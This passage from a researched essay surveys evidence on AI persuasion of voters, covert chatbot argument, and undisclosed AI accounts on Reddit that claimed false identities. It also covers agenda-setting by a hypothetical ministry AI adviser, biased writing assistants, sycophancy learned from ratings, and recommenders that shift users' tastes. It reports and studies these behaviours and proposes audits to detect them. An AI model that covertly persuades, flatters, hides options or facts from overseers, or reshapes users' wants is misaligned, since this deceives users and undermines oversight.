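Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports larger effects elsewhere, with shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one respondent in ten there changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The effect also reached double figures among some 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that voters had heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump. All of these figures measure stated preferences, which Rand warned are not the same as votes.

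Participants' views shifted even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing more about the AI may still reduce its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they saw its exact instructions beforehand.

Campaigns rarely shift opinion by even a few points. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison by testing recent models against actual campaign advertisements in the same kind of survey and measuring the share of people who supported each position. On college fees for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points and an advertisement by an estimated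 5.9. The researchers estimated the second advertisement's effect from an earlier study because a technical fault had hidden it.

The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation in the main comparison had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. So although the chatbots were more persuasive per person, they may not have been more persuasive per minute of attention. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, using older models, found no consistent difference between chatbots and advertisements.

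It is also unclear whether AI can build support as well as it can weaken opposition. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations that made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but never more confident. Smithsonian magazine, by contrast, reports that American voters became more certain of their preference after talking to a chatbot that supported it. If AI mostly makes people doubt their views, it could block a policy more easily than build support for one.

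### How much of the effect lasts

Most experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation. The few follow-ups show that part of the effect lasts a month, and much less of it lasts most of a year. The table includes the earlier comparison with advertisements from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025).

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Time between |
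|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policy issues | Varied by conversation | 36 to 42% of the first effect | One month |
| Lin and colleagues, American voters | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the first effect | One month |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), college fees for immigrants | About 13 points | About 5 points | Five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | Five to ten months |
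| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | 21 pence in the pound | None detectable | About four and a half months |

In the longest follow-up, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and AI's lead was only 1.5 points. The effect of one conversation with AI was nearly seven times larger at first than in this follow-up. For a campaign the day before a vote, the immediate effect matters much more than what people think ten months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change in opinion last.

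### Persuasion that nobody asked for

People in a survey have agreed to discuss politics. To test persuasion without that agreement, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

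Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of attitude, the conversation's effect was about ten times as large, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

Velez and colleagues say the gap arose because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. People mostly want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, and the covert chatbot had to wait until they mentioned economic policy. Even then, it probably could not say much without revealing its purpose, and if information density matters, a few remarks should persuade far less than a full debate. The open conversation also had the user's attention. The experiment changed all these conditions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.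 A future experiment could give both groups the same number of arguments and test whether hiding the purpose still makes a difference.

This study is the best evidence so far against the fear that a popular assistant could quietly reverse its users' political views within weeks. It covers one economic policy over eight weeks, and is weaker evidence about slow changes in what people want. It also doesn't cover people who consult a chatbot about the disputed subject every day.

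Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran an earlier and much cruder field experiment on the discussion website Reddit. The team used more than 30 undisclosed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best. Some replies drew on guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, based on their earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the material the experiment left behind.

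The accounts posted 1,532 comments. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, sometimes presenting itself as a trauma counsellor or the survivor of an ordeal. The team told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had finished. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, users were outraged, Reddit banned the accounts and the team withdrew its draft paper.

Forum users can award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view, and public reports put the totals at 6 to 12 per account. So undisclosed AI can persuade some people who have not agreed to an experiment. But these people had asked strangers to change their minds, and a delta records only a user's statement that their view changed, without measuring that view before and after. Readers also cannot tell from the published archive which method produced which comment. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three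 quarters of the comments cited outside sources, and that the AI relied on such sources more than human commenters did. This is consistent with the idea that AI persuades through the volume of information it provides, but cannot be used to test that idea.

Tadepalli looked for signs of superhuman persuasion in ordinary life and found none, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. Their absence counts against the more dramatic forecasts. It is weaker evidence against small effects, which would be hard to see in an election result, and against covert campaigns, which their organisers try to hide. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

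### From one conversation to a population

An effect on participants becomes an effect on a country only if people encounter the message and keep the opinion. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

change in the population = effect per person × share reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a conversation with an AI system raises support for a housing tax by 4 percentage points, 10% of people have that conversation, and 40% of the effect lasts until a referendum. Overall support at the referendum is then 4 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.16 percentage points higher, or 16 people in every 10,000. If all of them would otherwise have voted against the tax, the margin changes by 0.32 points. That could decide an extremely close vote but would not change the result of most votes.

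Reach is the least known of the three inputs. Researchers have dozens of experimental results on the effect per person and several follow-ups on how long it lasts, but little more than small trials on reach. When Chen and colleagues (2025) advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages. Most campaigns could not afford to pay everyone $1.

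| Case | Effect (points) | Reached | Lasting | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 10% | 40% | 0.16 |
| The vote is many months away | 4 | 10% | 14% | 0.06 |
| People respond as they did to the paid advertisement | 4 | 0.9% | 40% | 0.01 |
| A chatbot that half the population uses argues covertly | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.20 |

The last row is based on the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, and on the assumption that it fades like the others. Covert argument has a very weak effect on each person, but it could have a slightly larger total effect than the open campaign because it needs no recruitment. Only a company that already has a huge audience, or someone who had gained control of that company's model, could do it. A weak effect per user therefore doesn't show that a widely used system has no influence.

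The formula also assumes that people outside a survey respond as participants do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies make participants see the message and ignore whether people find AI-mediated campaigning acceptable. Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median guess was 14%, and guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

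Such guesses can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for advertising. They assumed that the chatbot's full survey effect would carry over, but used the most pessimistic guess for advertisements, 1%. With the median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, much less than AI. They also noted that advertisements were far easier to scale up.

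The formula also leaves out rival persuaders. In nearly all of these experiments, only one side makes its case. In a real campaign, both sides could use equally good chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out. Opponents can also attack a chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) observe that developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides can use the models.

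In the hypothetical housing ministry, these corrections mostly point the other way. The officials have to read the system's summaries, so it reaches nearly all of them, and housing comes up every day. If the ministry uses only one system, no rival AI argues against it. The fading of its effect also matters less, because the system can repeat its case before every decision, and an opinion about a grant only has to last until the minister signs. But officials know their subject, and in the 2026 experiments the AI's lead over humans was smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Officials also have colleagues, town councils and lobbyists arguing with them. None of these experiments tested people making official decisions with such advisers around them, so the effect on a minister could be well above or below anything in the tables.

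## Testing who sets the agenda

In persuasion experiments, researchers choose the statement that the chatbot argues about, but in a ministry somebody also has to decide which proposals reach the minister. This decision can matter more than arguing well, because an adviser never has to argue against an option it leaves out. An adviser can also get the result it favours without changing anybody's mind, by arranging the choices so that people's existing preferences lead to it.

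### Ordering the votes

Suppose three officials at the housing ministry have to choose between plan A (repair old flats), plan B (build new ones) and plan C (subsidise rents). The first official ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. They first vote between two of the plans, then between the winner and the remaining plan.

The first and third officials prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. No plan beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

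| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |

The plan left out of the first vote wins. Olken's Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture *Voting* uses the same rankings to show that whoever schedules the votes can get any outcome they want. If the ministry's AI system drafts the timetable, it could determine which plan wins without arguing for it.

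Officials who know one another's rankings can look ahead. If A meets B first, they can see that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. The first official likes C least, so he votes for B over A, his favourite, and B wins. Foresight changes which order produces which winner, but the scheduler can still get any plan if it knows how the officials will vote, because the three timetables in the table now lead to B, A and C. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) lists voters' foresight among the things one must specify before predicting a result, along with their preferences, the rules and what everyone knows.

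Without a cycle, the order of votes no longer decides the winner. If the third official ranked the plans C, B, A instead, B would beat both rivals and win in any order. *Agenda manipulation*, an article on the website LessWrong, discusses a theorem by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield on how easily such stable winners disappear when preferences change slightly. According to the article, rigging a real committee this way would be difficult, because members' preferences are hard to predict and they would probably notice. The article says the problem is more likely to arise by mistake. An AI system that has read years of minutes may predict preferences better than a person trying to rig the vote could, but a carelessly chosen order would be enough to change the result.

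*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) grew out of a real case. Plott and Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Members had strong and conflicting opinions about several hundred possible fleets, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. Their research suggested that the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision, though they did not know how wide a range of cases this covered. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the early experiments severely restricted conversation among committee members. Officials who can talk freely, such as three who have lunch together, might discover the cycle in their majority preferences and ask for another vote.

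### Making the only offer

The second example needs only one decision-maker, an official who wants the ministry to raise its spending on repairs from £20 million to £50 million. The AI system's recommendations consistently lean towards higher spending. If the official can only accept the system's proposal or keep the present budget, what is the largest proposal the official would accept?

Assume that the official dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The present budget is £30 million too low, so the official will accept anything that is at most £30 million too high:

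largest acceptable proposal = 2 × preferred budget − present budget = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80

This is a simple case of the model that Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain local spending referendums. They assumed that people vote yes when indifferent, so £80 million passes. A cautious proposer would ask for £79 million. If the official minded each pound of overspending twice as much as each pound of underspending, the limit would fall to £65 million, still well above what he wants.

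The proposer has more power when the present situation is worse. With a present budget of zero, the official would accept up to £100 million, and with £40 million, up to £60 million. At £50 million or above, the official would accept no increase. Romer and Rosenthal drew the paradoxical conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the voters then have a better fallback. They suggested Oregon's schools as a test. School boards there needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit based on what each district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, boards in districts with a low limit could win approval for larger budgets.

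The official in the example ends up £30 million from what he wants, although nobody has deceived or persuaded him. The proposer has power because there are no competing offers. If a junior civil servant could propose £50 million, the official would take it. The ministry's AI system has no legal monopoly over proposals, so it would have this power only if officials had stopped drafting alternatives.

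The system may have one advantage over the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because an adviser also describes the present situation. In the model, the law fixes what happens after a rejection, and voters know what that is. If the system's summary made £20 million of repairs look like £10 million, the official would accept up to £90 million. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who are unsure what the proposer wants but can rely on credible endorsements. For the official, such an endorsement could come from a surveyor or a town council with its own view of the proposal.

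In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that AI moves the selection of options even earlier. Software determines which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue, which removes many options before anyone makes a visible decision. They call this a fourth face of power, but it seems closer to faster agenda-setting, and they don't measure its effects.

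### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies have automated this kind of selection for years. Their ranking algorithms determine which posts appear in a user's feed and in what order, mostly by predicting what will hold the user's attention. Researchers can test the political effects by giving a randomly selected group of users a different feed.

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test changes to what users saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and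 Instagram* reports what happened when researchers removed political advertisements.

Later teams worked without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, most of them designed to reduce hostility between parties.

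| Experiment | Participants and duration | What changed in the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Newest posts first | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | Like-minded sources supplied 36% of content instead of 54% | None detected on 8 measures |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | Facebook and Instagram users, 6 weeks | No political advertisements | None detected |
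| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 X users, 1 week | 91% less exposure to them | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 X users, 1 week | 23% more exposure to them | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | About 1,200 X users, 7 weeks | Ranked feed instead of chronological | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
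| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | About 3,800 X users, 7 weeks | Chronological feed instead of ranked | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, 6 months | Five new rankings | Gap between feelings for one's own party and the other 1.5 degrees smaller |

The 2020 experiments greatly changed what people saw. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and almost halved exposure to uncivil content. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which cut political news. Neither change measurably affected polarisation. One likely reason is that political content made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. Almost everything in a housing minister's briefing concerns policy, so selection there can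 affect a much larger share of the content.

The null results also don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the effect Gauthier and colleagues found on X. The two studies used different measures and platforms, but their findings don't clearly conflict.

The X experiment also suggests why researchers may learn little from switching an algorithm off. X's ranked feed showed posts by news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed and posts by political activists 27% more often. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. Participants who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that following accounts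 can change people's views. Young Americans whom researchers rewarded for following progressive-minded video creators moved to the left on policy.

Gauthier and colleagues could not randomise which feed people had used before the experiment, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. But the ranked feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, which comes close to agenda-setting in the ordinary sense. The feed did not measurably change which party they identified with.

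Two of the experiments tested AI selection directly by having language models judge the posts. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The feed still slightly changed participants' feelings towards the other party, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. Stray and colleagues found no change in news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Only two of their five rankings detectably reduced polarisation on their own. Their extension did not work on phones, so participants still saw ordinary feeds there. Based on these experiments, AI selection seems to be a weak influence on how the public feels about politics, and one that most people would not notice.

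The companies' influence over the evidence is another complication. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the 2020 experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. So Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But Michael Wagner, an academic who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that although the studies were rigorous, Meta had set the research agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

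### Search answers, summaries and voting advice

AI search answers and news summaries also select what people see, but the feed experiments are only indirect evidence of their effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of search results can influence political beliefs, as well as studies that found little evidence that Google or YouTube isolates people among like-minded views. Search pages still show lower-ranked results, and people on X could still find demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. An AI answer usually doesn't show what it left out, so readers have to suspect that something is missing before they can ask for it.

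That should make omission more powerful in an answer than in a feed, though readers might also trust a single answer less. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people one of two accurate summaries of the same day's news that differ in a single story, then asking which problems the government should deal with first. A difference between the groups would measure the effect of including the story, even if nobody's opinion about it had changed.

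A chatbot that gives voting advice chooses which issues and parties to compare. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on six issues out of ten and with its rival on the other four. If the chatbot asks about only five issues, it could put the first party ahead by five to nil or the rival ahead by four to one. Everything it reports could be true, so a fact-checker would find no error. Repeating the test with different sets of issues would show that the result depends on which ones the chatbot selects.

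### Checking an AI adviser

The ministry can apply the same idea to its own system, with four checks:

1. **Log the options left out.** The ministry keeps the files the system received and any intermediate drafts, and records every option that appears there but not in the final briefing.
2. **Get a second list.** Civil servants or an outside body read the same files and list the options without seeing the system's list.
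3. **Vary the order.** The ministry randomises the order of options in briefings and the order of any pairwise votes.
4. **Compare the outcomes.** Officials decide some cases from the system's list alone and others from the combined list, with chance determining which.

The log contains only options that came up during the process, and it is less useful if the system decides what to record, since the system might hide facts about itself from those in charge. The second list fills part of this gap. Suppose the system lists 12 options, the civil servants list 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The civil servants found half of the system's options. If they also found half of all possible options, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are missing from both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

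This estimate assumes that the two sources miss different options. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true number is higher than the estimate. Another AI system trained on similar text would therefore be a poor second source, and a tenants' association might be a better one even if it knew less about budgets.

Varying the order of the options shows whether position affects the choice. If officials choose new building in 45% of cases when it is listed first and 30% when it is listed last, moving it from last to first raises its share by 15 percentage points. The system might introduce this bias by always listing new building first, or the ministry's old template might have done the same for years. Random ordering would reduce the bias in either case.

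The fourth check measures how the omissions affect decisions. Suppose officials choose new building in 50% of cases with the system's list and 35% with the combined list. With 200 cases in each group, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. With 50 cases in each group, the margin is about 19 points, and the same difference could be due to chance. A ministry that decides only a hundred large grants a year would need several years to detect even a slant this large. Officials may also remember options from the combined lists when they decide other cases, which would make the slant look smaller than it is.

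The feed experiments suggest two precautions. The first is for the ministry to compare officials who use the system with officials who have never used it, rather than rely on switching it off for a month to see whether decisions change. After a switch-off, officials may go on using the categories, contacts and habits they acquired from the system, just as X users kept following the same accounts. The second is to record which version of the system produced each briefing, in case the developer changes it halfway through the test, as Meta did with Facebook's feed.

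### Finding issues that never came up

These checks work best on a question the ministry has already taken up. It is harder to show that somebody kept a whole issue off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. A summary leaves out most of what is in the files, usually for good reasons, so an omission by itself proves little. A sceptic can also ask how anyone could observe a decision that never happened.

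Comparing the system's summaries with the letters it receives can reveal some of these omissions. Suppose tenants write to the ministry equally often about damp and about rent, but over a year the system's weekly summaries mention rent 40 times and damp twice. This could be because many of the letters about damp are copies from a single campaign, or because the summary template has a heading for costs but none for health. To test the template, the ministry could add a health heading to half the summaries, chosen at random. If those summaries mentioned damp more often than the others, the template was at least partly responsible. If they didn't, the ministry would have more reason to examine the system.

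Bagchi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a year of Facebook news views and found the drop that coincided with Meta's emergency changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also concerns a change over time. Such comparisons need records from before the change, and outsiders may lose access to those records. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022, and that X and Reddit had also become less transparent. A ministry that wants to make this comparison later should keep a sample of complete files and human-written summaries from before it introduced the system.

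Comparing sources doesn't reveal a gap they all share. If tenants stop writing about damp because their letters never achieve anything, both the letters and the summaries will omit it. Records from another region, or a survey that asks tenants about their homes, might still reveal the problem. But if tenants now think damp is normal, they may not mention it in a survey, and the ministry would have to send someone to inspect the walls.

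## Testing whether AI shapes what people want

Lukes's third dimension of power, shaping what people want, is hard to test for because researchers can't observe what people would have wanted without it. Similarly, an inspector can measure the damp in a tenant's walls, but not how much the tenant would mind it after growing up in a dry house. When this kind of power works, there is also no complaint to investigate. Bahrami (2025) quotes Lukes as writing that power is most effective when it is least observable. If so, failing to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent.

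### Whose judgement of their interests counts

Lukes argued in 1974 that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were free from the power others hold over them. Nobody can observe that choice directly, but researchers can look for people in similar circumstances who are less exposed to the power. Lukes relied on the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with badly polluted air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, although the company had hardly needed to argue against controls. Lukes reasoned that people would rather not be poisoned, so Gary's long inaction needed explaining.

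John Gaventa took this method further in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a poor coal-mining valley in the Appalachian mountains. A British-owned company held most of the land, and residents seldom protested. Gaventa compared similar communities under different degrees of control, traced how residents had come to stay silent, and looked at what people did when the company's control weakened. If people who seemed content start making demands as soon as demands have a chance of success, power probably explains part of their earlier contentment.

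The hypothetical housing ministry could compare two regional offices that serve similar towns, one that uses the AI system and one that doesn't. If new officials come to prefer repairing homes to building them only in the office that uses the system, the system may be the cause. But no two offices are quite alike, so something else could explain the difference. Removing an influence also may not reverse its effects. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes notes that people who censor themselves out of fear can come to believe in the limits they observe. Their wants might then stay the same after the threat is gone.

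None of this fully answers Polsby's objection to analysts who assign "real" interests to people. A comparison can show that power changed people's wants, but not which wants are real, because employers, parents and newspapers also influenced what people in East Chicago wanted. Lukes could safely assume that nobody wants to breathe poison, but there is no such obvious answer when the choice is between repairs and new building. He later accepted that what counts as a real interest depends on the analyst's framework, which the analyst must then defend. Polsby's objection is a good reason not to overrule contented people on matters of taste, but researchers can still find out what caused those tastes.

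One way to avoid imposing a view is to let the people affected judge for themselves, but they may judge differently before and after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The table sorts such cases by who approves. Its examples of the poet and the conspiracy theorist come from the same paper.

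| | Afterwards, the person approves | Afterwards, the person objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Beforehand, the person would have approved** | A pupil learns to enjoy mathematics | A man achieves his ambition to be a poet and hates the life |
| **Beforehand, the person would have objected** | A man comes to believe conspiracy theories and wants more of them | A woman sends a cruel message that an assistant wrote for her and regrets it |

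An outsider can call the cruel message a harm without imposing a view on the woman, because she would call it a harm herself. Lukes worries mostly about people like the conspiracy theorist, who are happy with a change they would once have rejected.

### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

Researchers studying AI can randomly assign who is exposed to an influence, which Gaventa could not do. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word, replace or ignore.

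People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still tended towards the assistant's view, though only about half as much as those who rushed. Even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

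*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, using newer models. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, were affected less, so the information in the suggestions can't be the whole explanation.

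The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, votes for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not. Telling people about the bias beforehand or afterwards made no difference. By contrast, chatbots that argue openly were less persuasive when people saw their exact instructions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

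In the school-test experiment, about 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Writers stop to consider each suggestion, and may respond to its idea even if they reject its wording. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Officials could do the same before opening the system's draft.

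Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the range, about as large as the 12.9 points on a 100-point scale that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026 after openly persuasive conversations, although the questions differed. But the researchers who found the half-point effect deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant and did not test whether the new opinions lasted. An opinion about fracking is also not quite a want, because someone may change it after learning a fact while still caring about the same things.

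*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to testing what people care about. It reports that short chats changed participants' moral judgements and that the change was still there 14 to 16 days later. Only 47 people, with an average age of 22, took part in the follow-up. The researchers also chose their sample size assuming a large effect, so the finding needs repeating with more people before anyone relies on it.

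### Flattery learned from approval

Ordinary training can accidentally give an assistant a slant that influences its users. Developers commonly show people several possible replies and ask which is best. They use the answers to train a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would choose, and then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly. If people choose replies that agree with them even slightly too often, agreement earns a slightly higher score, and training pushes the assistant towards flattery.

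Carroll and colleagues point out that people give these ratings after reading the reply. The reply can therefore change the rater's judgement, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding an inconvenient fact. An assistant can learn to do this without planning to influence anyone.

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026 and summarised by The Transmitter, 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering replies more, were more likely to return to the models that gave them, and often called those models objective or fair.

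Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were lower where users had already acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

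Sharma and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes such conversations more common. They wrote 360 prompts that invited unhealthy replies, such as a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the highest-scoring replies. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement changed little as the number of candidates grew, so this preference model was neither driving the problem nor correcting it. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

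Flattery may also change what people want from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Participants with an AI had up to 12 sessions with it. The flattering AI made dealing with people feel harder and less satisfying. For Lukes's purposes, this matters more than a changed opinion about schools, because someone who finds friends tiring has fewer people around who might disagree with the assistant.

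### Recommenders that gain from predictable users

Recommenders, such as the ranking algorithms behind social media feeds, choose which video, post or product a person sees next. A recommender can hold users' attention by learning what they like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the example of political extremists, who may be easier to predict than moderates. If so, a recommender would gain from making its users more extreme.

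Carroll and colleagues show with simple arithmetic how this could happen. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the recommender shows him one, he rates it −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. After n conspiracy videos the total is:

score = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

One video scores −100, two score 0 and three score 100. A recommender that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores highest by converting Bob, even though it counts his honest opinion at every step.

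A recommender that looked only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets clicks but eventually loses users' trust. Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would also protect him, unless he started out as a conspiracy theorist, in which case the recommender would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows only influence that every version of Bob would prefer to having no recommender. The two versions of Bob disagree, so the recommender can do nothing, and a tutor or therapist who followed the same rule might have to do nothing as well.

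Claims of influence also need a baseline, because tastes change anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggested comparing a recommender with one that shows items at random. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement made all users' tastes converge, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. On a measure that penalised unnatural shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one designed to avoid such shifts. Because the simulated users' tastes changed according to a set rule, the result shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to shift tastes, but not that YouTube or Facebook has shifted anyone's.

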